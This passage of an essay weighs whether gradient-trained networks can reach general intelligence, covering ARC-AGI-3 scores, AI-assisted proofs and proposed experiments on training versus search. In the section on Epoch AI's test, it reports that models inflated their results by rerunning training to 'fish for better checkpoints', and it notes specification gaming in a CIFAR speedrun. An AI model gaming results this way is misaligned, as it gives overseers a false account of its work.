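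Testing can go on for a long time, as it has with Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, which are easy for people and were at first very hard for AI. When developers beat one version, a harder one replaces it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asks how many more versions are possible, and whether anyone can speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI) while there is still a version that people can solve easily and AI cannot solve at all. Sceptics never risk being wrong if they always propose another test, and the same is true of defenders if they answer every failure by asking for a bigger budget.

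A mathematical proof could show, without any experiment, that gradient-based deep learning is not enough. Abbe and Sandon's theorem rules out the most general proof of this kind, so a proof would have to assume the conditions under which engineers actually train models. It would also have to define "nearly all cognitive work" precisely enough to reason about.

### What critics and defenders predict

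Chollet now expects a combination of methods. In a 2025 talk at Y Combinator's AI Startup School, he described a system that searches over discrete programs and uses deep learning to guide which ones to try. Ok's proposal similarly places a network inside an outer search. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, also wrote that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI".

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the *Nature* paper on networks that stop learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that large language models are a dead end. He objects that they imitate people, have no goals of their own, and don't learn from experience while in use. He expects systems that do learn from experience while in use to overtake them.

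Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, said repeatedly in 2025 that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. He favours networks that learn to predict the physical world in an abstract form and then plan with those predictions. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build them.

None of these three opposes gradient-based learning itself. LeCun's world models learn by gradient descent, and so do most of the reinforcement learning systems that Sutton's work inspired. If a scaled-up language model failed in the way Sutton or LeCun expects, that would be evidence against training mainly on text, or against freezing the weights, but it would do little to support Ok's argument.

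The defenders' forecasts don't separate gradients from other methods either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 455* that AI can already automate a major part of AI research and development, because it writes so much of the code. An automated researcher that relied on evolutionary search would fit all these claims and also support Ok's position.

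### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, with only rare rewards. The discrete moves, sparse feedback and hidden rules cover much of Ok's list. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people can solve every game.

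The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, so a score of 60 per cent doesn't mean the model finished 60 per cent of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

Frontier models scored under 1 per cent in March. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 in July and 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 in November. The later score depends on the setup, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, explains:

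| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score on the standard setup, 81.2 per cent.

The standard setup discards the model's private reasoning after every action, though its past moves and some brief notes remain available. It also drops the oldest messages once the conversation passes 175,000 characters. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces the older part with a summary. When OpenAI made these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

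Neither change alters the weights, and nothing outside the model proposes moves or compares plans. The adapted scores therefore reflect how well a gradient-trained network with a working memory explores and plans by itself. They are strong evidence against the idea that gradient training can't produce an agent for discrete worlds with sparse rewards.

Retained reasoning may not explain the whole difference between the setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at several levels of reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", the adapted setup still raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. If that setting turns private reasoning off, most of the gain came from something other than retained reasoning, perhaps a fuller record of the game.

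At its highest effort in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, so it didn't win by trying everything either. ARC Prize had expected humans to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. The model kept notes in its own shorthand, such as the length of each moving part and the order in which to extend or retract them. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote search programs for individual games, including separate solvers for a maze, its guards and their patrols.

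In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) calls these notes a vindication of his argument, made for nearly a decade, that AI needs symbolic models of the world, with explicit objects and rules. He may be right that such models are useful, but here a trained network wrote them without engineers adding a separate symbolic component. Marcus also says that too little is known about how the system works, and he expects it to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

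The games can't test that expectation. ARC Prize points out that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and it doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI. A bad move in a game also does no lasting damage, so ARC-AGI-3 barely tests Ok's point about irreversibility. The human baseline comes from ordinary members of the public, whereas superintelligence means outperforming the best humans.

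### Smaller systems on still puzzles

People have tried a wider range of methods on the older ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a solver with no neural network. It uses evolutionary search to find short programs that reproduce the examples, and it scored 13.33 per cent on the public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, compared with the neural system's winning score of 24.03 per cent.

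Gradient descent can also learn from very few puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the puzzles, and it scored 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports 35.69 per cent for another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights. Large pretrained models score over 90 per cent, far ahead of all these systems.

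The systems had different budgets, different prior knowledge and sometimes different puzzles, so comparing them is not a controlled test of networks against search. The combined score is good evidence that search helped one weak network in early 2026 or before, but it is little evidence about whether search helps strong ones.

Even within one system, it is hard to tell how much each part contributed to the result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on a compressed open model. On ARC-AGI-2, the system uses an outer search in which several agents write and test programs separately and another step revises their answers. On ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests its guesses about a game with short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules and reusable scripts in files, without any training on the test games. The systems scored 87.22 and 75.56,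 respectively, on the public leaderboards. Frieder attributes these scores to many design and training choices, none decisive alone.

### What the new proofs disclose

Mathematical proof is about as discrete as a task can be, since a proof is either valid or invalid. AI systems containing gradient-trained networks proved some of the most famous open conjectures in 2026, so an all-or-nothing verdict doesn't by itself make a problem unsolvable for such systems. Developers often leave out the details needed to judge how much of the work the network did alone.

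OpenAI gave an internal version of Astra ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which the main result had not advanced for at least ten years. As Willison (2026) reports, the model solved each for under $2,000 at an earlier model's prices, and OpenAI published versions of the proofs that Lean can check. He adds that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If there were none, the model is extremely reliable. If OpenAI tried 500 problems, each proof cost up to $100,000, and choosing the ten successes afterwards was a kind of selection.

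The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, using a non-public Anthropic model, proved it on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate. The run was too long to be a single pass, but it could have been one long chain of thought, thousands of parallel attempts arranged by engineers, or a search using programs the model wrote itself.

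A Lean certificate doesn't show whether Lean helped find the proof. Lean may have checked only the finished proof, or it may have rejected thousands of faulty steps along the way, which would make it the evaluator in an outer search, as it was for AlphaProof.

OpenAI's AI-generated results on matrix multiplication leave the same question open. In October 2026 the company published a method that multiplies two large n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, and outside researchers have since independently proved that it works. The method didn't rule out a faster one, but OpenAI released a separate proof in November that no method can bring the exponent below 2.25, as Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Lean has checked the exponent, so the result is secure, but the check doesn't show how the system found it.

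Faisal credits the result on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these problems, to the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude. Alpöge may have done part of the search by suggesting promising lemmas or abandoning bad approaches, but "working with" could mean anything from one prompt to months of guidance. Assigning credit for any of these proofs would require the full record of the run, including its failures, and a second run without the outer search or the human advice.

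### An invention the models did not make

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. The published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper.

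On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusted for time, the figure was 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models then inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Evolutionary search has the same problem when it keeps the highest of many noisy scores.

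This failure probably has little to do with gradients. SDPO trains networks by gradient descent, so the models failed to improve gradient learning, which is different from gradient learning failing to solve a task. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still didn't match SDPO's results, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them. The models could also run any experiment within their budget, including a search over methods.

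Ok could reply that this kind of research has exactly the traits in question, because its feedback is slow, noisy and expensive, and that gradient training left the models bad at coping with such feedback. That may be right, but the test didn't run the same model inside an evolutionary search, so it can't show that such a search would have done better.

A related task suggests that clear feedback matters a lot. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes models that tried to shorten the time a network needs to reach 94 per cent accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. As the paper's title indicates, Fable 5 beat the previous best solution, although it also exploited loopholes. Each attempt produces a time that anyone can compare with the record, whereas a new training method needs long runs before anyone can distinguish its benefit from chance.

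### Crossing training with search

The most direct experiment would give the same pretrained model the same tasks in four conditions, with its weights either frozen or updated and with outer search either present or absent. These are invented success rates:

| | No outer search | Outer search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights frozen | 20% | 50% |
| Weights updated | 45% | 55% |

Here search adds 30 points to the frozen model but only 10 to the updated model, so training can replace most of what search provides. If the bottom right figure were 90 per cent, search would add 45 points to the updated model, and each method would make the other more valuable. Ok should expect search to add a lot in both rows, while someone who thinks gradient learning is enough should expect the bottom left cell to catch up as the budget grows.

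All four conditions need to use the same amount of computation. By the usual estimate, a model performs about two operations per weight to write a token and about six more to train on it. The computation for 1,000 attempts with frozen weights is therefore enough for only about 250 attempts with updates. The TTT-Discover experiment on GPU kernels came close to this design, but it used the same number of samples for each version, which favours the versions with training.

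The main confound is learned search. A model in the "no outer search" column can still try and reject ideas in its chain of thought, or write a search program if it has a computer. The experimenters would have to limit the length of its reasoning and its use of code, then repeat the whole experiment without those limits. The limited run would test the network alone or nearly alone, while the unlimited run would test whether people need to add a search that the model can't supply itself.

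### Does search matter less as models grow?

Running the same four conditions on a family of models, from small to very large, would show whether the benefit of outer search shrinks as models grow. Defenders of gradient learning should expect it to fall towards zero as networks learn to do more of what search does, as happened for small boards in Jones's experiments with Hex. Ok should expect it to persist, especially on tasks with discrete options and late rewards.

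Easy tests would make the benefit of search appear to shrink even if it didn't. If search raises a small model's score from 60 to 80 per cent and a large one's from 96 to 98, the gain falls from 20 points to 2, yet search halves the number of failures both times. Better tests would have no maximum score, or would measure how much extra training a model needs to do equally well without search. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so there may be few suitable tests for the largest models.

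### Problems the model never solves

The dispute over pass@k is about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. To test this, researchers could collect problems that a base model fails to solve in a million independent attempts, which would give 95 per cent confidence that its success rate on each problem is below about three in a million. They would then train the model by reinforcement learning on other problems and retest it on the collected ones.

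If the trained model succeeded in half of its attempts, its success rate on these problems would have risen at least 150,000-fold, which is too large an increase to reasonably call a mere gain in reliability. Those who think such training only makes a model better at what it can already do expect the rate to stay near zero. Ok would presumably expect an evolutionary search with the frozen model to solve more of the problems than training does, so the experiment should include such a search with the same budget.

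Outside help is the main confound. A worked solution from a stronger model, a hint in the prompt or a reward for each correct step can supply the missing idea. Easier practice problems are less clearly outside help, because people also learn from them, so both the trained model and the evolutionary search should receive the same ones. The test problems should require proofs that Lean can check, since a million guesses will get many short numerical answers right by luck.

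### Months of work with nothing but gradients

A longer trial would test Sutton's objection. An agent would do a series of unfamiliar jobs over several months, and the experimenters would erase its conversation and files after each one, so that it could carry lessons forward only through gradient updates to its weights. A second agent would have frozen weights but keep its notes. A third would use gradient updates and also reset its least useful units to new random weights, the remedy that worked against loss of plasticity.

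Models can already improve somewhat with practice by using notes. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of Earthborne Rangers, a board game. But ten plays are too few to reveal a slow decline, and improvement from notes isn't evidence about weight updates. Epoch AI looked for an obscure game in which models start out weak and nothing obvious prevents them from improving, and a longer trial would need jobs with the same properties.

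If gradient learning is enough for this purpose, the first agent should keep improving and remember its early jobs. Ok should expect the first agent to forget them or to learn more slowly over time, and the third agent to do better. The second agent tests Sutton's view, since he would expect its frozen weights to limit it however good its notes are.

The first agent might fail only because its step size was wrong. Researchers can normally rerun a short experiment with other settings, but few could run 50 versions of a six-month one. They would have to choose the settings in shorter trials, and settings that work for a week may not work for half a year.

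### One chance to get it right

Testing Ok's point about irreversibility requires a task in which mistakes are permanent. For example, a robot might have to carve a shape it has never made from each of 20 stones, with no way to mend a broken one. A single policy could learn from each stone before starting the next. Ok would instead advise using a varied population of strategies, so that one bad strategy can't ruin every stone. The robot could try 20 strategies on one stone each, or try a few and then use the best on the remaining stones.

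Ok should expect the population to win. Defenders of gradient learning should expect the single policy to do at least as well, because it starts with a good model of how stone breaks and has to learn only how these stones differ. If every member of the population fails on its only stone, there is nothing to select.

Twenty trials on one task are too few to show which method is better. If one method carves 14 stones correctly and the other 10, chance could easily explain the difference, so researchers would need many different tasks with few trials in each. The main confound is practice in a simulator. A robot that has broken a million virtual stones learned from those, not from the 20 trials, and it could undo its mistakes while learning. Both methods should get the same simulator and the same amount of time in it, and some tasks should use materials the simulator doesn't cover.
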